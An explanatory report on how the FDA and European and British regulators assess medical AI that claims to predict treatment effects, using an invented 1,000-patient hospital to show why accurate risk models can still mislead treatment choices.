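# How regulators should assess medical AI that claims to predict the effects of treatment

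## What does it mean for a medical AI system to predict the effect of a treatment?

Clinical prediction models are programs that use a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Some are short regression formulas and others are large neural networks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) mention one of each in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The regression model estimates the risk that a patient will need a permanent stoma after surgery for an obstructing bowel cancer. The neural network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart traces that show a normal rhythm. Such software is often legally a medical device, so a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence its maker must produce.

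The usual evidence for a medical AI system is a comparison of its outputs with patients' records. This works for atrial fibrillation, because a patient's record can show whether the patient had it. Other tools predict, or seem to predict, what would happen to a patient on one treatment rather than another. Such a prediction can't be checked against the patient's record in the same way, because each patient got only one of the treatments. Research systems now simulate these alternatives. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes one that alters a few characteristics of patients admitted with COVID-19 and generates the course that might have followed. The study left out choices of medication because of unresolved methodological problems, and according to the paper, the field has no widely accepted way to evaluate simulated treatment choices.

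### A hospital with 1,000 patients

Suppose that 1,000 people come to a hospital with the same infection, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors give a drug for it to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones. The hospital's (invented) records look like this.

| Patients | Got the drug | Of whom died | No drug | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
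| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Among both severe and mild patients, those on the drug died less often than those not on it. Yet the bottom row shows that, overall, 25% of patients who got the drug died, against 18% of those who did not. The drug looks dangerous in the overall figures because four in five patients on it were severely ill, and severe patients die more often with or without it. Epidemiologists call this confounding, which occurs when a factor that influences who gets the treatment (here, severity) also affects the outcome and so distorts the comparison.

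The drug's effect is the difference between how many patients would die if the hospital gave it to everyone and how many would die if it gave it to no one. If everyone got the drug, 30% of the 500 severe patients and 5% of the 500 mild ones would die, a total of 175 deaths, or 17.5%. If no one got it, 250 severe and 50 mild patients would die, a total of 300, or 30%. The drug would therefore prevent 125 deaths per thousand patients, while the raw comparison suggests that it causes 70. This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and death, which we can stipulate only because the hospital is invented.

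### Four claims about one patient

Now a severely ill woman arrives, and the hospital has software trained on those records. The screen might show any of four statements about her.

The prediction "her risk of dying is 34%" is based on the 170 deaths among the 500 severe patients. It is a *risk under current care*, the chance of the outcome if patients go on getting treatment as they did in the data the model learned from. The 34% is an average of the death rates on the drug (30%) and off it (50%), weighted four to one because these doctors gave the drug to four in five severe patients. If their prescribing changes, the figure will be out of date. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) add in *The risks of risk assessment* that "current care" is often so poorly defined that nobody can tell what it would mean for a particular patient.

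"Without the drug, her risk is 50%" is an *interventional claim*, a claim about what would happen to patients of a given kind if they did or did not get a named treatment. Her doctors need this figure to decide whether to start the drug, and the 34% figure would have misled them.

A *treatment-effect claim*, such as "The drug would cut her risk by 20 percentage points," concerns the difference in risk between two options, so both risk estimates must be right, or wrong by the same amount. The size of the effect also depends on the patients. The same drug cuts risk by 5 points for mild cases and by 12.5 across the whole hospital. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call the hospital-wide figure an average causal effect, and the figure for patients who share certain characteristics a conditional average treatment effect. The 20-point figure also describes a group, which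 is why Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, call such predictions "individualized" rather than individual.

Suppose she gets the drug and survives. "Without it she would have died" is an *individual counterfactual claim*, a claim about what would have happened to one particular patient under a treatment they did not get. The records cannot support it, even in a hospital with no hidden confounding. Death rates of 50% without the drug and 30% with it would arise if the drug rescued 20 of every 100 severe patients and harmed none, but also if it rescued 50 and killed 30 others who would otherwise have lived. Trial data can put bounds on how often each happens, but cannot show whether the drug rescued her or she would have lived anyway.

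A bet that Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook shows how much this claim differs from the other three. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling tails is no better than calling heads as a policy, so the interventional effect is zero. But on the toss you lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

Researchers use these words loosely. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) applies "counterfactual prediction" to a model of heart risk in people who take no statins, which is an interventional claim in the terms above. Luijken and colleagues prefer "prediction under interventions", because the outcome still lies in the future when a doctor consults the model, so nothing is yet contrary to fact. The word "counterfactual" in a product's description therefore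 does not reliably show which kind of claim its maker is making.

### Potential outcomes and the do-notation

The standard notation for such claims gives every patient two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what would happen to her with the drug, Y(0) is what would happen without it, and the drug's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to data from ordinary practice in 1974. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, because once she has taken the drug, no later data collection can reveal Y(0). Nobody can therefore observe the drug's effect on her, a problem that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

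Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between tries, as people do when they flick a light switch and conclude that it controls the lamp. The other is to compare averages across groups, which gives an average effect instead of the effect on an individual. Doctors can't try another treatment on a patient who has died, so medicine relies on averages for outcomes such as death. Holland argued that both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

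The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a notation that keeps the two kinds of average apart. P(Y | T) is the probability of outcome Y among patients who were observed to have treatment T. P(Y | do(T)) is the probability of Y if someone stepped in and set the treatment to T for everybody. In the invented hospital P(death | drug) is 25% and P(death | do(drug)) is 17.5%. Both figures average the same two death rates, 30% for severe patients and 5% for mild ones, and differ only in the weights:

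- P(death | drug) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%, weighted by the patients who got the drug;
- P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, weighted by everyone in the hospital.

In general, if Z is the confounder, P(Y | do(T)) is the sum over all values z of P(Y | T, Z = z) × P(Z = z). Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives this formula for observational data on a drug, with gender instead of severity as the confounder, and notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions behind it. If the doctors had also chosen treatments by how frail a patient looked, and nobody had recorded it, the formula would still give an answer, but it would be wrong and nothing in the records would show the error.

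Pearl sorts questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) and argues that information from one level does not by itself answer questions on a higher one. Predictions of risk under current care are on the first level, interventional and treatment-effect claims are on the second, and claims about what would have happened to one patient are on the third. He writes that passive observation alone cannot establish an interventional claim, "regardless of how big the data". A better training objective does not help if it refers only to the observed data. To support claims above the first level, a developer needs an experiment or an assumption from outside the data about how patients came to get their treatment.

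### Estimands

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a prediction is meant to estimate (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026, *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*). Either the woman's 34% or her 50% could appear on a screen as "risk of death", and a doctor would know which one it was only if the estimand were stated.

Luijken and colleagues list what the statement has to contain when a model is to inform treatment: the population, the moment at which doctors will consult the model, the treatment options, the outcome with its time horizon, and the measurements the model uses. The treatment options need to be defined carefully. In their example, a woman with a high-risk pregnancy is at the start of labour, and the outcome is serious harm to mother or child within 72 hours. Her risk could be predicted under several options: an immediate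 caesarean; vaginal delivery with no caesarean at any point; vaginal delivery first, with a caesarean if her doctors would usually turn to one; or a caesarean as soon as the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. Her risk may differ between these options even though her measurements are the same.

"On the drug" is also ambiguous. Hernán and colleagues distinguish the effect of being assigned or prescribed a treatment from the effect of following the treatment plan. A patient who stops because of serious side effects may still be following the plan, if the plan allows for that, but one who stops because they dislike the doctor is not. Without further analysis, a model trained on prescriptions estimates something closer to the effect of prescribing.

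Drug regulators already use this vocabulary. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns the rules for approving medicines, issued the E9(R1) guideline, which describes an estimand by its population, treatment conditions, outcome variable and summary measure. Both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency have implemented it. Hernán and colleagues note that the comparisons behind clinical and regulatory decisions are almost always effects in populations. A maker who claims to know what a treatment would do for a particular patient is therefore claiming more than regulators ordinarily ask drug companies to show.

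### Accuracy: AUC and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, and it is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can be high even when the predicted risks are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but relying on them would lead even women at extremely high risk to miss the surgery they need.

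Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur, can detect that error. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example that if a model is well calibrated, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. When developers compute the AUC or calibration on data they did not use to build the model, they are measuring a form of held-out accuracy.

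Suppose the only input to a model of the invented hospital is whether the patient got the drug. The model predicts a 25% risk of death for patients on the drug and 18% for the rest. These match the actual death rates exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But anyone who reads the difference between the two predictions as the drug's effect will conclude that the drug raises the risk of death, when it actually lowers it.

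The model discriminates weakly, with an AUC of only 0.55, but a higher AUC would not show that it predicts the drug's effect. A model whose only input is severity returns 34% and 9%, is just as well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.69, yet it contains no information about the drug. A model with both inputs would get the drug's effect right in severe and mild patients alike, and its AUC would be 0.71. A reviewer who had only these scores would hardly notice the difference. Testing the models at a second hospital would not expose the problem either if the doctors there choose patients for the drug in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not establish that a model can aid decisions, and their argument applies even to ordinary risk models that aren't meant to predict treatment effects.

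### Claims that a product makes without stating them

Software that displays only a risk can still make an interventional claim if its users are meant to choose treatment based on that risk. For example, *Quality statement 3* (2015) from NICE, which sets quality standards for the health service in England, calls for a high-intensity statin for adults whose 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. The evidence that statins work comes from elsewhere, but the score has to estimate the person's risk without a statin. Van Geloven and colleagues find that QRISK3, the score that British general practices use for this decision, instead estimates risk under current care. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) compares four ways of handling treatment in a risk model and concludes that only the untreated risk can inform a decision to start treatment.

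Without the missing evidence, doctors at the invented hospital could give patients a drug that doesn't help them. Suppose the software displays a 34% risk of death for severe patients, and the instructions tell doctors to give the drug to anyone above 20%. The display would have been the same if the drug were useless in severe cases and 34% of patients died whether or not they took it.

Not every risk score claims to predict the effect of a treatment. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that non-causal prediction models may be futile or even harmful. They argue that these models are built to estimate the probability of an outcome, not to show what would happen if a risk factor were changed. Van Geloven and colleagues themselves accept ordinary models for care planning and for offering patients psychological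 support. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review of a field where most models forecast the course of disease under observed care, likewise accepts them for monitoring but not for selecting a therapy. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because it depends on intended use, the purpose that a manufacturer states for a device. A hospital can use a figure of 34% to plan beds without assuming anything about the drug's effect, but instructions that tie the same figure to a prescription imply a claim about that effect.

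### Counterfactual explanations describe the model

In explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable, "counterfactual" has another meaning. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the output. For example, the system would have approved your loan if your salary had been £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) acknowledges that such statements describe only the system and "need not reflect reality". Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, distinguish these explanations from causal inference, which starts with an "if", such as a treatment, and estimates the outcome. A counterfactual explanation starts with the desired output and searches for an "if" that produces it, using whatever correlations the model learned in training.

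The model whose only input is the drug produces a valid explanation of this kind: "If this patient had not received the drug, the predicted risk would have been 18% instead of 25%." This correctly describes the model's predictions, but a doctor who acted on it would withhold a drug that saves lives.

People sometimes treat what predicts an outcome as if it caused the outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people in all. In the first, 93 participants rated how strongly they would recommend steps such as taking an advanced degree or buying an office plant to a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some heard nothing about AI, some saw an AI system's prediction of the friend's salary, and some also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor. The explanations made people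 more willing to recommend the steps, but the prediction alone did not. The explanations did not change how well people thought the factors predicted salary. The participants were lay people thinking about pay, and doctors may be warier. In the second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

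## What do the FDA and other regulators require of machine-learning devices?

The FDA assesses medical software by the maker's intended use, the harm a wrong output could do, and how closely the product resembles one already on the market. It does not sort software by whether it claims to predict the effect of a treatment, so two products that make the same claim can face very different scrutiny, and one may face none.

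### When software becomes a device

A product is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify on its own. Congress excluded several kinds of software from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. These include software for hospital administration, wellness apps unrelated to disease, and electronic patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The FDA therefore has no authority over the software if administrators at the invented hospital use the 34% risk of death to plan beds, but it may if the maker sells the same prediction to help doctors choose a drug.

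The FDA places devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices have been Class II and have gone through 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already legally on the market, the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route instead, and may then serve as a predicate for others. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence from the maker. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

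A company with a new score for the risk of death can use an earlier score for the same risk as its predicate. If it also wants to claim that the software identifies patients who will benefit from a drug, that is a new intended use, and the earlier score no longer serves as a predicate. The company must find a device that already makes such a claim, or apply for PMA or De Novo authorisation, as the maker of the prostate-cancer software ArteraAI Prostate did. Companies therefore have a reason to report only the risk and let doctors draw their own conclusions about benefit.

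### Which decision support is exempt

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

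- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or a genetic sequence.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, guidelines and published studies.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. (Software that advises patients is a device.)
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

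A ranked list of treatments can meet all four criteria. In one of the FDA's examples, software works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help a patient most and lists the drugs in that class. This is a claim about treatment effects, but the FDA treats the software as exempt if the doctor can see how it reached the answer.

Two nearly identical examples show how that condition affects whether the FDA regulates software. In both, the software ranks approved treatments for a patient by analysing outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The FDA exempts the software that ranks chemotherapy drugs, which gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and summarises the strength of each one, including whether it was randomised. It regulates the software that ranks depression treatments, which does not supply the full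 reports or identify the best matches. The exemption means that doctors could start using the chemotherapy rankings without the FDA checking them first.

Doctors can reasonably be left to check software's treatment rankings when these come from randomised trials they can read. They are less able to check a model that learned from hospital records, because they cannot spot confounding by something nobody recorded. The FDA allows exempt software to use machine learning, and recommends that makers describe their method, data and validation results in plain language. Its recommendations do not mention how treatments were chosen for the patients in the data.

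Software that gives one answer instead of a list of options fails the condition that it not direct a doctor's judgement. But the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, a score for the risk of future cardiovascular events, and a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The transplant tool makes an interventional claim about having the operation. A patient deciding whether to have a transplant also needs to know their chances without one, which records of people who had the operation do not show.

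The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions. It counts as devices both a score that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours and software that judges whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency now considers urgency under the condition on independent review. People rely too readily on automated suggestions, especially when they have no time to consider anything else. The agency's leniency towards software that gives a single answer applies only if the software meets every other condition, so software that makes urgent recommendations does not qualify.

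On 7 January 2026, a day after issuing the new guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Under the older document, makers were to establish a valid clinical association between the software's output and the patient's condition, correct processing of the input data, and a clinically meaningful output in the target population. A valid clinical association is not enough to support a claim about treatment effects, so the withdrawal did not remove a causal test. The decision-support guidance, reissued three weeks later, still lists the withdrawn document among the FDA's existing policies.

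### An accuracy-based submission, step by step

When the FDA does review a machine-learning device, the main evidence is usually a test of accuracy. Suppose a company has software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Its submission might go as follows, using invented figures.

1. The company states the intended use. The software alerts radiologists to possible clots in adults whose doctors suspect one. This settles which patients belong in the test.
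2. It sets a *reference standard*, the answer that will count as correct for each scan. Three radiologists who have not seen the software's output read every scan, and the majority decides.
3. It assembles an independent test set of 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The radiologists find clots in 100 of them.
4. It runs the software. The software flags 90 of the 100 scans with clots, a *sensitivity* of 90%, and correctly leaves 855 of the other 900 alone, a *specificity* of 95%.
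5. It computes the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold at which the software raises an alert.
6. It compares the results with targets that it fixed in advance. With 100 clots in the test, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%, so the software passes if the target was a lower limit of 80%.
7. It repeats the analysis in subgroups. The software found 76 of 80 clots in patients over 40 but only 14 of 20 in younger ones. Sensitivity in the younger group is 70%, with an interval from about 48% to 85%, and a reviewer might reasonably ask for more young patients.

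The FDA cares a great deal about the makeup of the test set. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said in April 2026 that developers should validate algorithms in the population they are intended for. In its decision-support guidance, the agency faults a hypothetical mammography product, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because its maker did not tell doctors whether the development and validation data were independent.

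All the figures in steps 4 to 7 depend on the reference standard. Radiologists can provide one for a blood clot, but no patient's record can provide one for a treatment-effect claim. If a company used death within 30 days as the reference standard and followed the remaining steps, its submission would show only how well the software predicts risk under current care. The subgroup analysis would not help, because it would compare predicted deaths with recorded deaths in the young and the old without testing the drug's effect in either group.

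### The evidence behind authorised devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 devices that the agency authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues considered high-risk had a prospective study.

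Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study in the summaries of 505 (56%). They classified 41 of those studies (8%) as prospective and 12 (2%) as randomised.

The public summaries leave things out, so FDA reviewers may have seen studies that the two surveys missed. A retrospective study can also be adequate for software that finds clots, since the clot is on the scan whenever the company tests the software. The figures are more worrying for software that guides treatment. Even a randomised study may not measure the effect of a treatment. If a company randomly assigns radiologists to work with or without its software, it learns whether the software helps them read scans, but not what effect any drug has.

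### Draft guidance and planned changes

The FDA's broadest advice on AI submissions is a draft from January 2025 on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. It recommends how makers should document design and development, deal with bias, and describe their plans for monitoring a device after launch, according to *FDA issues draft guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, below the agency's top priorities. The document was still a draft in April 2026, when Tarver said that the device centre planned to finalise it. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance does not bind makers, even when it is final.

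A maker who significantly alters a device after the FDA has authorised it generally has to make a new submission. This rule suits devices that stay much the same, but not software that its maker expects to retrain. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed *predetermined change control plans* (PCCPs), in which a maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025 (Yoo 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

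The agency generally expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a company could use a plan to retrain a risk score on newer records, but not to turn it into a tool for choosing drugs. If the plan only requires sensitivity and AUC to stay above a certain level, the retrained score can pass even if any treatment effect that doctors read into its output has changed.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

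A fixed test set suits software that takes a scan and returns a yes or no, but generative AI, which produces text or other content, takes open-ended questions and may answer the same question differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA states that the paper proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations about evidence for future submissions. The agency asked 26 questions and invited comments until 19 October. Formal rules could be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a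 briefing by the law firm Covington.

Accounts differ on whether any such device is on the market yet. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised one, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. The disagreement may be over whether a device with a language model counts as a generative AI device when fixed rules determine its medical decisions.

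The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out its four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care;
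- action under a clinician's supervision;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on this axis, and advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin is high, though both are only information. Software that acts by itself would be less risky if it prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than if it started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

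Informing and directing differ by degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. By this reasoning, "the drug would cut her risk by 20 percentage points" would be more directive than "her risk is 34%", although neither sentence tells the doctor what to do. The FDA's example of non-directive information, a cardiovascular score, is less convincing because rules such as NICE's for statins turn a high enough score into advice to prescribe. The agency has not said how much evidence it would want at each point on the grid, and Covington notes that it is unclear how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

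#### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA compares its approach to how doctors qualify, first by passing examinations and then by practising under supervision. The equivalent of the examinations is "benchmarking", a set of non-clinical tests of the finished product, including all its prompts and safeguards, rather than the underlying model alone. A maker would choose from ten elements according to the product's use and risk. Innolitics lists these elements and the behaviour each is meant to test.

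| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Escalating in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift in long conversations, without refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
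| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, encouraging too much reliance on the device |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, inputs in a different order |
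| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic devices only | Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

None of the ten elements, as Innolitics describes them, tests whether a predicted treatment effect is correct. The test of clinical knowledge comes closest. If a product states how much a drug reduces deaths, and a good trial has measured this in similar patients, an examiner can check the product's figure against the trial. The test would also catch a product that suggested a drug the patient must not take. But if the product estimated the effect from hospital records, and no trial has measured it in similar patients, the examiner has no correct answer to compare it with.

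Readers who know the word "calibration" from risk models could misread it in the table. The FDA is concerned here with false confidence, so a product might do well by admitting that the evidence on a drug is contested, without showing that its predicted effects match real ones.

Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. Clinicians are good judges of whether advice follows accepted practice, but they are less able to judge a product sold on the claim that it can predict who will benefit when doctors cannot. If the panel disagrees with the software about a patient, either could be right, and if they agree, both could have learned from the same confounded experience. The FDA would allow a language model to grade the product's answers if it is independent of the company and the model's developer,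 but this would not establish the right answer either.

#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

After benchmarking, the maker would confirm that the product works in clinical conditions. The FDA describes five ways to do this, from least to most rigorous, and says a prospective study may not be necessary in every case.

In a *retrospective evaluation*, the maker runs the product on data from past patients. In a *shadow deployment*, the maker runs it on current patients but hides the outputs from their clinicians. Neither method changes anyone's treatment, so the maker sees only the outcomes of the care doctors chose. If doctors at the invented hospital keep giving the drug more often to severely ill patients, a shadow deployment there will collect newer data with the same confounding.

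*Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors. They can show whether the product asks the right questions, but not how treatment affects a disease, because the actors are only pretending to be ill. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the FDA also sees a role for simulations and virtual patients in testing. Virtual patients respond to treatment only as their designers assumed they would, and the FDA has separate guidance on when to trust such simulations. In *clinician adjudication*, clinicians assess how the product handles real cases, which presents the same difficulty as expert panels.

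The fifth form is a *prospective clinical study*, which may be a randomised controlled trial. It is the only one of the five that can include an experiment on treatment, depending on its design. A trial that randomly assigns doctors to use the product or not measures the effect of having the product. To check the product's predicted treatment effects, the maker can instead randomly assign patients to the drug or no drug and compare the predictions with the effects in groups of patients. The FDA's proposals do not distinguish these designs, at least in the accounts by Innolitics and the law firms.

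According to WSGR, the FDA asks whether makers should sometimes compare a product with the care that patients would probably get without it, such as a doctor's unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or no intervention. This counterfactual comparison concerns the effect of the device, so a product could pass by sending patients to a specialist sooner, even if its statements about drugs were wrong. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

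### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, software for diagnosis or treatment falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, though some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent assessment organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence.

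Rule 11 treats a risk score and a predicted treatment effect alike if doctors would use them for the same decision. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. EU guidance on software breaks that evaluation into a valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance, much as the FDA's withdrawn document did. An assessor could demand causal evidence to support a stated benefit, but the Regulation has no separate category for causal claims.

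The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is in a device that a notified body must review, and it places extra duties on the makers. They must manage the quality of their training data, provide for human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that level in the instructions for use. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028. The Act has no separate requirement for claims about the effects of treatment, so a maker could meet its accuracy duty with the same held-out test that it would send to the FDA.

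Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. These rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move more of it into higher classes. The classes also depend on purpose and risk, and the rules do not treat causal claims separately. Through its AI Airlock programme, the MHRA works with companies to find out how to test AI devices that do not fit the existing rules well. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

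## Why can an accurate model still give wrong advice about treatment?

A model can match patients' records closely and still mislead a doctor who is choosing a treatment. One reason is that some of the patients in those records had already received the treatment. Developers usually deal with this in one of three ways, and van Geloven and colleagues show that each leaves a "causal blind spot". Further problems can arise when doctors act on the predictions, because their decisions change the outcomes that the model was built to predict.

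### Treatment as a predictor

A developer can enter treatment into the model as another fact about the patient, like age or blood pressure. A doctor can then switch the entry from "yes" to "no" and see the predicted risk change, which looks like a comparison between treating and not treating the patient.

PREDICT is a set of equations for estimating a person's 5-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers used the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and one of the inputs is whether the person takes drugs to lower blood pressure. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes these drugs and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her predicted risk was 15%. When they changed only the entry for the drugs, to show that she was not taking them, it fell to 11%. Someone who read this difference as the effect of the drugs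 would advise her to stop taking them.

The likely explanation is confounding. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease. The equations do not include that history, so the input for the drugs partly stands in for it. Including this input can make the model's predictions more accurate, because people on the drugs develop heart disease more often, but it can also make the model more misleading about treatment.

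The way patients are selected for a dataset can also create misleading associations. In several models built only from heart patients' data, obesity predicted a lower risk of death. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that this is because obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have another cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may be deadlier. Obese patients would then be less likely to have that other cause, but gaining weight would not remove it from a patient who has it.

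A third error arises when the model includes a consequence of the treatment or habit. Williamson and colleagues studied COVID-19 deaths in the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, and in their model current smokers had a lower risk of death than non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it was in effect comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs. This hides much of the harm from smoking. Williamson and colleagues warned against reading the result causally, but policymakers at first did so anyway, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

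Changing the treatment entered into a model gives a valid estimate of the treatment's effect only if the other predictors account for all the confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and the way patients were selected has not distorted the comparison. Developers usually choose predictors because they improve accuracy, and a model can be accurate without meeting any of these conditions.

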